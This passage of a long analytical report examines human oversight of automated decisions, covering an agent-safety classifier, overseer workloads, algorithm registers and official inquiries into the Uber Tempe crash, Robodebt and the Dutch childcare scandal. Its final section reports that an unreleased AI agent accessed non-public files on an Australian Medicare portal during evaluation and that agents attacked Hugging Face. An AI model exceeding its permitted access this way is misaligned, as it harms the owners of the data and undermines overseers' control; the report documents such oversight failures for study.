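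The testers and the classifier also missed many of the same commands. Testers caught only six (about 5 per cent) of the 116 that got past the classifier, so using both would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. The two layers share a weakness, as the caseworkers and the complaints office did in the illustrative example.

Anthropic published these results to support a product decision. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The comparison also omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. Since 14 August 2026, the classifier has replaced permission requests by default in new sessions on several of the company's plans. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

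### Workload, authority and outcomes

| Job | Workload | Authority to disagree | Whether the overseer learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | At least five conversations a week, alongside teaching | They can criticise an answer but not stop it | Seldom, because their feedback changed the assistant once |
| Radiation staff | Treatment plans, at a faster pace than before | They can adjust or reject a plan | In part, because they see colleagues' reasons, but several plans may be valid |
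| Hotline screeners | A decision on each report | They can depart from the score, sometimes only with a supervisor's approval | In part, because a report that nobody investigates may never show whether the decision was right |
| Developers | Large amounts of code and, in some products, dozens of permission requests a day | They can reject the work, stop the agent or write the code themselves | Often quickly, when tests run, though some faults appear much later |

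The tutors had a light workload but still didn't find their job satisfying. The developers had wide authority but did not check everything, while the screeners, whose authority was more restricted, resisted wrong scores. This suggests that independent information matters at least as much as the formal power to override, but comparing four jobs that differ in so many other ways can't establish it.

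The small studies can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. All eight tutors doubted their impact, but they all worked on one course under one lecturer, who had decided to hold back their feedback. Even if they had been a random sample of overseers, the result would be compatible with a true share as low as 63 per cent. The study of 17 developers shows which shortcuts people take, but not what share of developers take them or how many faults get through as a result.

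Without comparison groups, these studies can support only limited claims about causes. Nobody can say how much of the dosimetrists' slowness came from RadPlan, for example, without comparing them with colleagues who kept working by hand. A city could make such a comparison when it introduces a tool by giving the tool to ten of 20 caseworkers, chosen at random, and to the other ten six months later. If all 20 decided the same test files by hand at the start and again just before the second group got the tool, the city could compare how the two groups' skills had changed. With ten people in each group, it would detect only a large difference.

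### One correction from caseworker to provider and back

In the benefits office, the loop that the tutors lacked would have to run through two organisations. Suppose the tool refuses a gardener's claim because it treats her summer income as if she earned at that rate all year. A caseworker overrides the refusal, and two colleagues override similar ones in the same week, which is enough to trigger a report about a recurring error. The deadlines below are illustrative, and each one after the first runs from the end of the previous step.

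| Step | Record | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Log entry with the file, the version of the tool, the reason and the document that settles the matter | The caseworker | Same day |
| Check | Decision on whether she was right, with the rule on seasonal income | The review desk | Two working days |
| Report | Description of the fault, with the three files, names removed, and a count of similar refusals | The manager in charge of the tool | Five working days |
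| Diagnosis | Reply on whether the provider can reproduce the fault, and its cause | A named engineer at the provider | Ten working days |
| Repair | New version, with test results for all groups of applicants | The provider's product manager | 20 working days |
| Acceptance | Results of the new version on 100 of the city's old files with known answers | The manager in charge of the tool | Five working days |
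| Reply | Note to the three caseworkers on what they reported, what changed and from what date | The manager in charge of the tool | Two working days |

The whole path takes up to 44 working days, almost nine weeks, from the third override. The AI Act sets no deadline for an ordinary error of this kind, so the city would have to write the provider's deadlines into the purchase contract. The contract should also require the provider to answer if it decides against a repair, which it may do if the tool still meets its declared accuracy. It should state that reports cover individual decisions, since people in the Avola study could not tell whether the reports to that tool's developer covered them.

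The manager should take self-employed applicants off the tool when she sends the report. If she waited for the repair, the tool would make 30 wrong recommendations a day about them for another 35 working days, or 1,050 in all. Caseworkers who catch 60 per cent of these errors would let 420 through. But if 100 self-employed people apply each day and each decision takes 30 minutes by hand, the city would need about five extra caseworkers until the new version arrives.

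Repairing the tool doesn't help people the city has already refused. The head of the review desk would need a list of earlier refusals for the same reason and a deadline for reopening them, perhaps 20 working days from the report. Once the new version is in use, the blind sample can show whether errors about self-employed applicants have become rarer. The manager should send the caseworkers that result as well, because they can't tell from a note about the provider's change whether it worked.

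The manager's reply to the caseworkers is the easiest step to skip, since no applicant is waiting for it and the tool works the same without it. The reply takes a few minutes and gives the caseworkers information about their impact, which the tutors lacked for most of the term.

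## Studies of public registers

In the benefits office, an override can lead to a repair of the tool only through the city and the provider. If the manager never sends the report, nobody else is likely to find out. A register could involve outsiders and improve safety in four ways. An organisation that has to list its systems may discover some it had lost track of. A regulator may find systems to inspect. An applicant may learn that a tool played a part in her refusal and whom she can complain to. Researchers may be able to compare systems across organisations.

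Much of the research on these effects comes from the Netherlands, where Amsterdam published one of the world's first city registers and the national government followed in 2022. The goals in the Dutch government's *About the Algorithm Register* include more trust in government, a stronger position for citizens and companies, and more accountability. These goals are mainly political, so it would be unfair to call the register a failure for not catching errors. But lawmakers who count registration as a safeguard need to know whether it catches them.

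### How much the Dutch register covers

The national register is growing steadily. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), the interior ministry's letter to parliament of 9 September 2025, reports 675 entries at the start of that year and 1,000 by the date of the letter. *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (Digital Government, 2026), an article on a government website, reports over 1,300 entries from more than 500 organisations by April 2026. The register therefore gained about 40 entries a month between September and April. The ministry's target of 1,600 entries in 2026 requires slightly fewer per month, so it looks within reach.

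Nobody knows how many entries a complete register would have. *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (Open State Foundation, December 2024) called the promise of a complete register in 2025 unachievable and put progress after two years at only 2 per cent. With some 675 entries, 2 per cent would imply about 34,000 government algorithms. The total depends heavily on what counts as an algorithm. Rotterdam's current rules, set out for the city council in *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025), exclude general software such as Excel, tools that only summarise or display data, and tools that only look something up. A city with the same software but a broader definition would have many more systems to register, and its register could seem less complete than Rotterdam's.

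The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). In October 2024, the Court found only about 5 per cent of these systems in the public register. Ministries have since promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

Dutch public bodies have no legal duty to register their algorithms. In its March 2025 research plan, *Onderzoeksplan algoritmes*, Utrecht's court of audit (Rekenkamer Utrecht) still expected such a duty to be introduced. Six months later, the state secretary for the interior wrote to parliament that a legal duty was not appropriate for now. The state secretary relies instead on a common framework that auditors can check and on agreements between public bodies, but concedes that complete and correct registration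 depends on solid supervision, and has asked the central government's audit service to test the entries for quality and completeness. That test matters more than the next few hundred entries, because the present count doesn't show whether public bodies are registering their riskiest systems first.

### Taking stock inside the organisation

The best evidence that registers help concerns the organisations that fill them in. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands and analysed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees came from public organisations that publish registers, and others from the oversight authorities and watchdogs that are supposed to use them. She concludes that registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations, with a potential disciplining effect. De Troya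 and colleagues summarise her argument as being that an organisation that has to fill in an entry has a reason to list its systems, identify their risks and check that it has done something about them. An Amsterdam official similarly says in the Digital Government article that openness about an algorithm pushes the organisation to stay critical of it.

The mechanism is plausible. In the benefits office, the person who fills in the entry has to ask which version of the tool is running and who is responsible for it. If nobody knows, asking reveals the gap. But Nieuwenhuizen describes the effect as potential, and interviews can't measure its size. Staff who run a register also have some reason to believe their work is worthwhile, which may bias their answers.

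Rotterdam set up its register as part of an effort to list its high-risk algorithms, after its court of audit criticised the city in 2021. In 2024 the auditors looked again and identified more than 60 possibly risky algorithms, some of them very advanced, according to *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, an article in the local government trade publication Gemeente.nu. In mid-September, about two years after the city began applying its new governance rules, its register listed 20 algorithms, eight as high-risk and 12 as low-risk. Even if all 20 were among those the auditors identified, at least two thirds of the auditors' list was missing from the register.

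Listing a system is also easier than following up on it. An internal evaluation by the Gemeente Rotterdam, the city administration, found that the register's fields needed to improve in quality and that the city did not yet know enough about how it re-evaluated systems already in use. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) similarly concluded that Utrecht had a policy for responsible use but had not firmly established it in practice. Departments applied the internal guidelines inconsistently and mostly did not follow up or monitor the risks of their algorithms. The auditors interviewed city staff and examined five high-impact algorithms more closely, so their finding rests on more than the wording of register entries.

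The Utrecht auditors recommend a better register together with more central control, stricter ethics assessments and proper training for staff. This combination makes sense because a caseworker who notices a recurring error needs to know that someone at the city is in charge of the tool, and the register could give her the name. Rotterdam's internal register already names the process owners, the officials responsible for the work in which a system is used. It also includes systems still in development, whereas the city's public register covers only systems in use. For safety, the internal register may be more valuable than the public one because the people who can read it can also fix problems.

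### Regulators looking for systems to inspect

The oversight authorities in Nieuwenhuizen's study did not find the Dutch registers useful, although a register should be most useful to regulators that start with no information, since they can't inspect a system they don't know about. She also found that public organisations disclose information selectively.

Selective disclosure does more damage than random gaps would. Suppose a group of cities runs 60 risky systems, 15 of which work badly. The cities register 20, mostly harmless ones, and two of these work badly. An inspector who checked every entry would miss 13 of the bad systems and conclude that one system in ten works badly, when the true share is one in four. If the cities had registered 20 at random, the inspector would have found about five bad systems and got the share roughly right.

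Rotterdam's most serious case came to light through a 2021 audit of a tool that the city's work and income department used to detect unlawful benefit payments. The auditors found that some of the tool's variables could unintentionally select people by ethnicity, which the law forbids. The city had also trained it only on benefit recipients who had been re-investigated. If officials had re-investigated some groups more often than others, the tool would have learned from their choices as well as from fraud. The city switched the tool off immediately.

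To find this fault, the auditors needed the variables, the training data and the authority to ask for both. A register entry could at most have shown that the tool existed. That is still useful because it saves the first round of letters asking each department what it uses. But a regulator that relied on entries alone would have missed the fault.

### Applicants and the people who help them

De Troya and colleagues report that the Rotterdam Court of Auditors concluded in its 2024 report that it was not clear whom the city's register was meant to inform. The court's director also told the council that the city was not very transparent towards residents about the algorithms it used. Without a defined reader, officials can't decide what to write. A resident wants to know what happened to her application, a lawyer wants the legal basis and the date of the last assessment, and an engineer wants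 to know about data and error rates. An entry that tries to serve all of them can easily be too vague for the engineer and too technical for the resident.

In May and June 2023, the team behind the national register, the Algoritmeregister, asked different groups of users what they expected and which functions were missing. The team planned to repeat the study once the register was fuller. The site had already been online for some time, so the answers came too late to decide the first list of fields.

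An applicant can't find out from a register whether a tool misread her income, because the register describes the system only in general. She would also have to suspect that a tool was involved before she looked for its entry. In workshops that de Troya and colleagues held on one Dutch city's register, an employee of the ombudsman said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The register offered freedom of information requests as a way to get more detail, but staff from civil society organisations thought that residents would seldom make them and that experts like themselves were more likely to.

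The city could cheaply remove part of this difficulty by including in each refusal letter a link to the tool's entry, the income figure the tool used and the name of the office that handles complaints. The applicant then wouldn't need to know that a register exists. The income figure and the office's name would help her almost as much without a working link, though.

Some critics, including the Rotterdam auditors, would rather have register entries written for intermediaries such as regulators, journalists and advocacy groups, who can interpret technical information and act for people who can't. This is probably the better audience, but the present entries would still need to change. The watchdogs Nieuwenhuizen interviewed were intermediaries of this kind, and they did not find the registers useful either.

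### Comparisons by researchers

Researchers have had somewhat more success with registers. Bagchi (2025) used the national register and other public documents for *AVG Onderzoek*, a study of how the ten largest Dutch municipalities comply with data protection law when they use algorithms. Without a register, a researcher would have to start by sending each municipality an information request and waiting for the replies. The interior ministry says that scientists and supervisors increasingly use the register, although citizens remain its main intended readers.

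Comparisons between cities depend on the quality of the register entries. If Rotterdam lists 20 systems and a city of similar size lists 40, the second city may use more algorithms, define them more broadly or report them more honestly. Researchers can't tell which from the registers alone. They can use the registers to find systems and draw up questions, but they shouldn't treat the number of entries as a measure of how much a city automates, let alone how safely.

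### The charge of "ethics theater"

In *Dutch Comfort*, a response to an editorial by the philosopher Luciano Floridi about the registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, Cath and Jansen (2021) question whether registers can govern automated systems at all. The two registers contained only a limited number of the cities' systems. Cath and Jansen argue that attempts to present AI as normal strip it of its context and politics, and so encourage "ethics theater" at a time when automated systems in the welfare state have proved dangerous.

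They question the assumption that a city should use the tool at all. An entry for the benefits tool would describe its purpose, data and safeguards, but not the argument for leaving the decision to caseworkers alone. A reader might then assume that someone had already settled the matter. The Rotterdam auditors raised a related objection three years later. Their main criticism was that officials were making choices about ethical risks that the elected council should have made.

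*Dutch Comfort* is a commentary and does not measure what the registers changed. Later research supports its point about selective disclosure but qualifies its charge of theatre, because an exercise staged for the public can still make officials check their own systems. A report by Rotterdam's auditors has since prompted the city council to adopt the framework of political values they had recommended for its use of data and AI. It is harder to credit the register with that decision, although officials who have to list their systems may find it easier to tell a council what it is deciding about.

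### Britain, the United States and China

Other countries have made different choices about who has to register and who reads the result.

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. It is better designed for safety than most registers, with fields for how people review the tool's output, what training they need, how someone affected can appeal, and how well the model performs. An entry would therefore connect oversight, literacy and registration in one document. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but only 33 records were public in January 2025, as the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained in its March 2025 report on AI in government.

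American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI under a 2020 executive order. The December 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses, but left out the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department's individual uses. The inventories have probably grown since then. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined earlier inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in those of 15 out of 20 agencies. A duty to publish evidently does not produce complete entries by itself.

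In China, the state is the main reader of the algorithm register. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. They submit a self-assessment of the algorithm's security, and the public sees a much shorter version. This avoids the problem of an unclear audience, since the regulator knows what it wants and can demand details that no company would publish. But the regulator's aims include control over what people read, and outsiders can't check whether it acts on faults that harm users.

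| System | Who must publish or file | Who first decides whether a system belongs | Main intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch national register | No legal duty; public bodies have made commitments | The public body | Citizens |
| UK recording standard | Central departments and some other public bodies | The department | The public |
| US federal inventory | Federal agencies, with exceptions for defence and intelligence | The agency | The public and the president's budget office |
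| Chinese filing system | Companies with influential recommendation services | The company, under the regulator's supervision | The regulator |
| EU database | Providers of Annex III systems and public deployers | The provider | The public, except for a restricted section |

In every row, the organisation with something to disclose makes the first judgement about whether it has to.

### New York: when employers decide whether the law applies

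New York City has tested this arrangement on private firms through Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions must commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city has no central register, so each employer publishes the summary on its own website.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretionary decision. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. A firm whose recruiters consider the score alongside an interview and a reference can decide that the law doesn't apply to it, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

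In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The employers without a published audit might have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law didn't cover their tool because their recruiters had enough discretion. The investigators couldn't tell which, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty. Employers also have a reason not to publish, because an audit that shows unequal results could help a rejected candidate sue.

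Enforcement did not resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Under the New York rules, firms benefit from claiming that a person decides, whether or not that person catches any errors. A city with a benefits tool could make the same claim under such a law, since its caseworkers sign every decision. The EU's rule is better in one respect, because a provider that claims an exemption for an Annex III system must still register that claim. But a provider that decides its product is not an Annex III system at all leaves no more of a record than the New York employers did.

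### What the EU database can show before 2028

On the sensible reading of the postponed rules, no system has to be in the EU database before 2 December 2027, so a search in October 2026 can't produce a list of high-risk systems, whatever the state of the website. Until then, a missing entry can't be used to tell whether a city uses a tool or whether the tool is safe.

The database will also start with large gaps, because the Act exempts many systems already on the market and never requires private deployers to register. A tenants' group that searched for the city's tool in 2028 and found nothing would have to ask the city whether the tool was exempt, unregistered or no longer in use. The city could make this clear by registering voluntarily or publishing a list of the older tools it still runs.

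### What an outsider would need to see

To detect a failing system, an outsider needs information that changes when the system gets worse. A system's purpose, legal basis and dataset names stay the same even if its errors double. The table's middle column is based on the entry for Avola, the Dutch welfare tool that de Troya and colleagues studied. The right-hand column shows what the invented city could publish each quarter, with illustrative figures.

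| Information | Avola's entry | A useful entry for the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Unclear whether the impact assessments covered the version in use | Version 4.2, in use since 3 March |
| Error rate | No figure | 5 per cent of 3,250 files in the blind sample; 30 per cent among self-employed applicants |
| Override rate | Only that the caseworker has the final say | 12.5 per cent overridden; 24 per cent of those overrides correct |
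| Incidents | Nothing to show what the tool's incident reports covered | One suspension of two days, with its cause and the repair |
| Contact | Routes for complaints and information requests, but no department named for the requests | The manager in charge of the tool, who must reply within ten working days |
| Last review | Unclear when the assessments took place | 1 June; next review due on 1 September |

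The right-hand column would have shown the problem with self-employed applicants in the first quarter. It would also show that three in four overrides are wrong. A journalist who saw only that caseworkers overrode one in eight recommendations might well conclude that oversight was vigorous.

Rotterdam has taken a step in this direction. Versteeg's framework requires entries in the city's internal and external registers to set out roles and responsibilities, risks and countermeasures, and performance requirements. But performance requirements are only targets, so a reader who knows that a tool should be right 95 per cent of the time still needs to know how often it was right.

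With 3,250 files in the quarterly sample, a measured error rate of 5 per cent for the whole office would be accurate to within about 0.8 percentage points either way. For the 325 self-employed applicants in the sample, the margin would be about five points. That is small enough to show that their error rate of 30 per cent is far above the average, but too large to detect a small improvement.

But they would arrive late. If the tool's errors rose from 50 to 100 a day at the start of a quarter, it would make 3,250 additional wrong recommendations before the next entry appeared. The manager's weekly check has to catch sudden deterioration. A public entry is better suited to cases where the manager has known about an error for months and nobody has made her act on it.

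### Secrecy, trade secrets and effort

The security objection is strongest for tools used to decide whom to investigate. The ACM, the Dutch competition and consumer regulator, publishes its most important algorithms but describes some of them only in broad terms. One of its staff told Digital Government that full openness about certain algorithms could undermine the regulator's supervision. A company in a cartel could avoid detection if it knew which pricing pattern triggered inspections.

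This is a good reason to withhold selection rules, but not an overall error rate, which would give a cheat almost no help in avoiding detection. Some detailed figures are riskier to publish. If the city revealed that its tool wrongly grants benefit to most applicants with income from abroad, a few people might falsely claim to have such income. The city could give that figure to the regulator and publish the rest.

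A provider can reasonably object that publishing its source code would reveal trade secrets. Outsiders would also gain less from the code than they might expect because, as de Troya and colleagues point out, they cannot understand a decision from the code without the data behind it. But the number of wrong recommendations in the city's own sample describes the city's decisions and reveals nothing about how the provider built the model. The provider may still dislike the publicity, so the city should secure the right to publish these figures in the purchase contract, while it still has bargaining power.

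The objection about administrative effort deserves more sympathy. De Troya and colleagues say a lack of expertise or resources probably explains the thin impact assessment for Avola, and they warn critics against dismissing such efforts as insincere. A shared register helps a little, and Amsterdam reduced its management costs by merging its own register into the national one in January 2025.

Most of the staff time goes into producing the figures. If a caseworker needs 30 minutes to decide a file by hand, a blind sample of 50 files a day takes 25 working hours, more than three full-time posts. Copying the result into a register once a quarter takes perhaps an hour. A city that already measures its errors can therefore hardly object that publishing them is a burden. If a city doesn't measure its errors, changing the registration form won't solve that problem.

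Requiring three posts for every tool on the list would be unreasonable. The Dutch city that uses Avola also listed a tool for monitoring improper waste disposal, which it classed as low-risk and has since retired. A short description and a telephone number would have been enough for that tool. The Utrecht auditors recommend distinguishing more clearly between high-impact and small algorithms to increase transparency. This distinction could also help a city focus its effort on tools whose mistakes can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

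## Inquiries into failures

Most research on oversight examines one safeguard at a time, such as a course, a screen or a register. An official inquiry examines all the safeguards that might have stopped a single failure, often with legal powers to demand documents and question witnesses. The four failures compared here are a fatal crash of a test car, two national benefits scandals, and an AI agent's access to government files. The comparison covers what the people in charge knew, what they could change, who they could escalate problems to, and whether evidence of harm reached anyone able to stop the system. No inquiry can rerun events with better training, stronger powers or a register, so any judgement on whether these would have helped is an inference.

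### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group of the ride-hailing company Uber. Software was driving it, and an employee in the driver's seat had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact.

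| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian comes into an attentive driver's normal field of view |
| About 2 | Full braking could still stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back emergency braking for one second |
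| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | She begins to steer |

The NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor. She had completed a three-week course that taught operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and she had driven this route 73 times in automated mode. She could also brake or steer at any moment, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

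The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also found that Uber assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. The other factors it cited were that the pedestrian was impaired and crossed away from a crosswalk, and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

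Uber's managers had more chances to prevent the crash than the operator did. The company trained its staff to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software could not predict that a pedestrian would do so. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

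About five months before the crash, Uber had also withdrawn the second employee from each car so that it could run more cars. A second person might have seen the pedestrian and would almost certainly have noticed the operator's phone. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but an operator driving alone had no colleague in the car to report her.

Evidence of the danger was available before the crash. A camera filmed every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Managers should have seen from this that the problem went beyond a few careless individuals. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched a recording of this operator.

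A check on the operator's attention would probably have helped prevent the crash. Uber later installed cameras that sound a chime and alert a supervisor when an operator looks away for several seconds. They would have sounded an alarm earlier in the same trip, when she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. More AI literacy would probably not have prevented the crash, since she already knew what her job was and why it mattered. More power to intervene would not have helped either.

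Arizona already knew about Uber's test cars, so registering them would have given the state no new information. At the time, a company could test with a person on board without applying for permission or submitting a safety plan. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application, including a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate it before issuing a permit. Such a review goes well beyond registration. An expert who asked how Uber knew that its operators were watching the road might have discovered that the company seldom checked.

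### Robodebt: a calculation nobody had to check

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight of the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits for the other six months. The scheme would treat her as having concealed earnings of 1,000 dollars in each fortnight she was on benefits. The invented benefits tool made much the same mistake with the gardener's summer income.

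Compliance officers had previously investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers when they had paid someone. Under Robodebt, an automated process asked recipients to disprove the calculation, sometimes for income from years earlier. If they could not, the agency demanded the money. The scheme wrongfully recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and the government agreed to a 1.2 billion dollar settlement in 2020.

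Some officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people whom an earlier inquiry had referred to it, reports that the Department of Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. But the proposal that a cabinet committee approved on 25 March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The commission concluded that a general manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

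Staff lower down also objected. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that an assistant director in the compliance branch had reservations in 2014 about an untested policy. Other public servants said they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left. These staff could report problems to a manager but could not stop the scheme.

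Recipients had trouble even reaching someone who could correct a single debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no telephone number. The short-term employees the department hired to handle the large number of enquiries lacked the necessary knowledge.

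By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix its practical problems. Meanwhile, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent body that handles complaints against the government, was investigating, and it had both the evidence and the standing to challenge the scheme.

The Ombudsman received the 2014 legal advice, but officials misrepresented it. According to the inquiry's findings, as quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, they falsely suggested that the scheme had changed since the advice was given, and withheld the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have shown that it had not. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. The commission found that a second senior official had intentionally misled the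 Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct and concluded that it did not have enough admissible evidence for a criminal case against either official.

The scheme continued for another two and a half years. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, and in November the government stopped using averaging as the only basis for a debt.

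The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme was flawed from the outset because it assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight. The commission treated the lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing.

AI literacy would have made little difference, because understanding the method requires only division by 26, and the staff who objected understood it. The Royal Commission's 57 recommendations include training, but mainly in law and the duties of public servants, such as training for in-house lawyers in protecting their professional independence. Better-trained phone staff might have corrected more debts one at a time.

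If an officer had been required to find out what a person actually earned in the relevant fortnights before the department demanded money, this would probably have interrupted the sequence, because a payslip was enough to show the error. But the rule would have slowed debt recovery considerably, and managers would have been tempted to let officers sign off without checking.

The effect of registration is harder to judge. If the department had published the averaging rule and its legal basis in 2015, lawyers and welfare groups could have challenged both more than a year earlier. The Royal Commission calls for similar disclosure through a plain explanation of how automated decisions work and access to the business rules so that independent experts can examine them. But the scheme ran for nearly three more years after the public learned about averaging, so a register would probably have started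 the argument sooner without settling it.

The commission's other recommendations address the broken connections more directly. Frontline staff should have a way to give feedback, and managers should have to respond to it. Officials should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, who should keep a log of communications with the department. The government should consider a body that can audit automated decisions.

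The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and the Ombudsman. The record on transparency is worse. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, the national audit office found that the agency now responsible for benefits had published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols, which describe how it compares its records with those of other bodies. The agency had also not fully implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on data matching.

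### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority's benefits office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare allowance, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. Early estimates put the number affected at about 26,000 parents, and many more have since applied for compensation. A parliamentary committee examined the affair in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned the following month.

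An algorithm contributed to the scandal, but it did not set the size of the debts. The office used a risk classification model to score applications, and employees reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* said that the model gave these employees no reason for a high score. They were overseers in name only, because they had no way to tell whether there was any basis for suspecting the applications the model had flagged.

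The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated the office's use of nationality and published its findings in July 2020. The office's model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator, and the authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. The office had also kept data on the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens after it no longer needed the data. The authority later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros.

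The repayment rule did even more damage. If a parent could not prove she had paid her own share of the childcare costs, the office reclaimed the whole allowance instead of the part in dispute, so a missing receipt for a few hundred euros could lead to a debt of 10,000 euros. The office also treated parents as suspects because they used a childminding agency it was investigating. If it decided a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused her a payment plan based on what she could afford.

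People inside and outside the office recognised the injustice years before it ended. In March 2017, one of the office's lawyers wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice. That August, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in the same group in a report and also recommended compensation.

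Parents who tried to appeal often could not find out which documents were missing. Their objections went unanswered for long periods, and the office gave incomplete files to parents and courts. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so even a parent who reached a judge might lose under the same harsh reading of the law that the office used.

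The parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and officials, but also the administrative courts and the parliament that had passed the strict law. A wider parliamentary inquiry reached similar conclusions in February 2024 and warned that the same could happen again.

Literacy training might have helped the reviewers if it had taught them to treat a high score as a reason to look at a file rather than as evidence of fraud. They would still have needed to know why the model had flagged the file. The power to reclaim only the disputed amount would have helped far more, because it would have turned many ruinous debts into small ones. But the office believed the law forbade this, and the courts agreed, so a caseworker could hardly have claimed that power herself.

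Registration might have achieved more here than in the other three cases. An entry that named nationality among the model's inputs would have given the data protection authority, a journalist or a lawyer a reason to intervene at once, which a vaguer entry such as "applicant data" would not have done. But even a complete entry would have exposed only the discrimination in choosing whom to check. The repayment rule would have stayed in force, and most of the debts would have remained.

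### An OpenAI agent on a government portal

The most recent case involved an AI agent working without a caseworker or driver. In June 2026, OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model as an agent on tasks that included researching medical spending. The agent accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, while Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

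Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time. OpenAI began reviewing past training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, and discovered the access during that review. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

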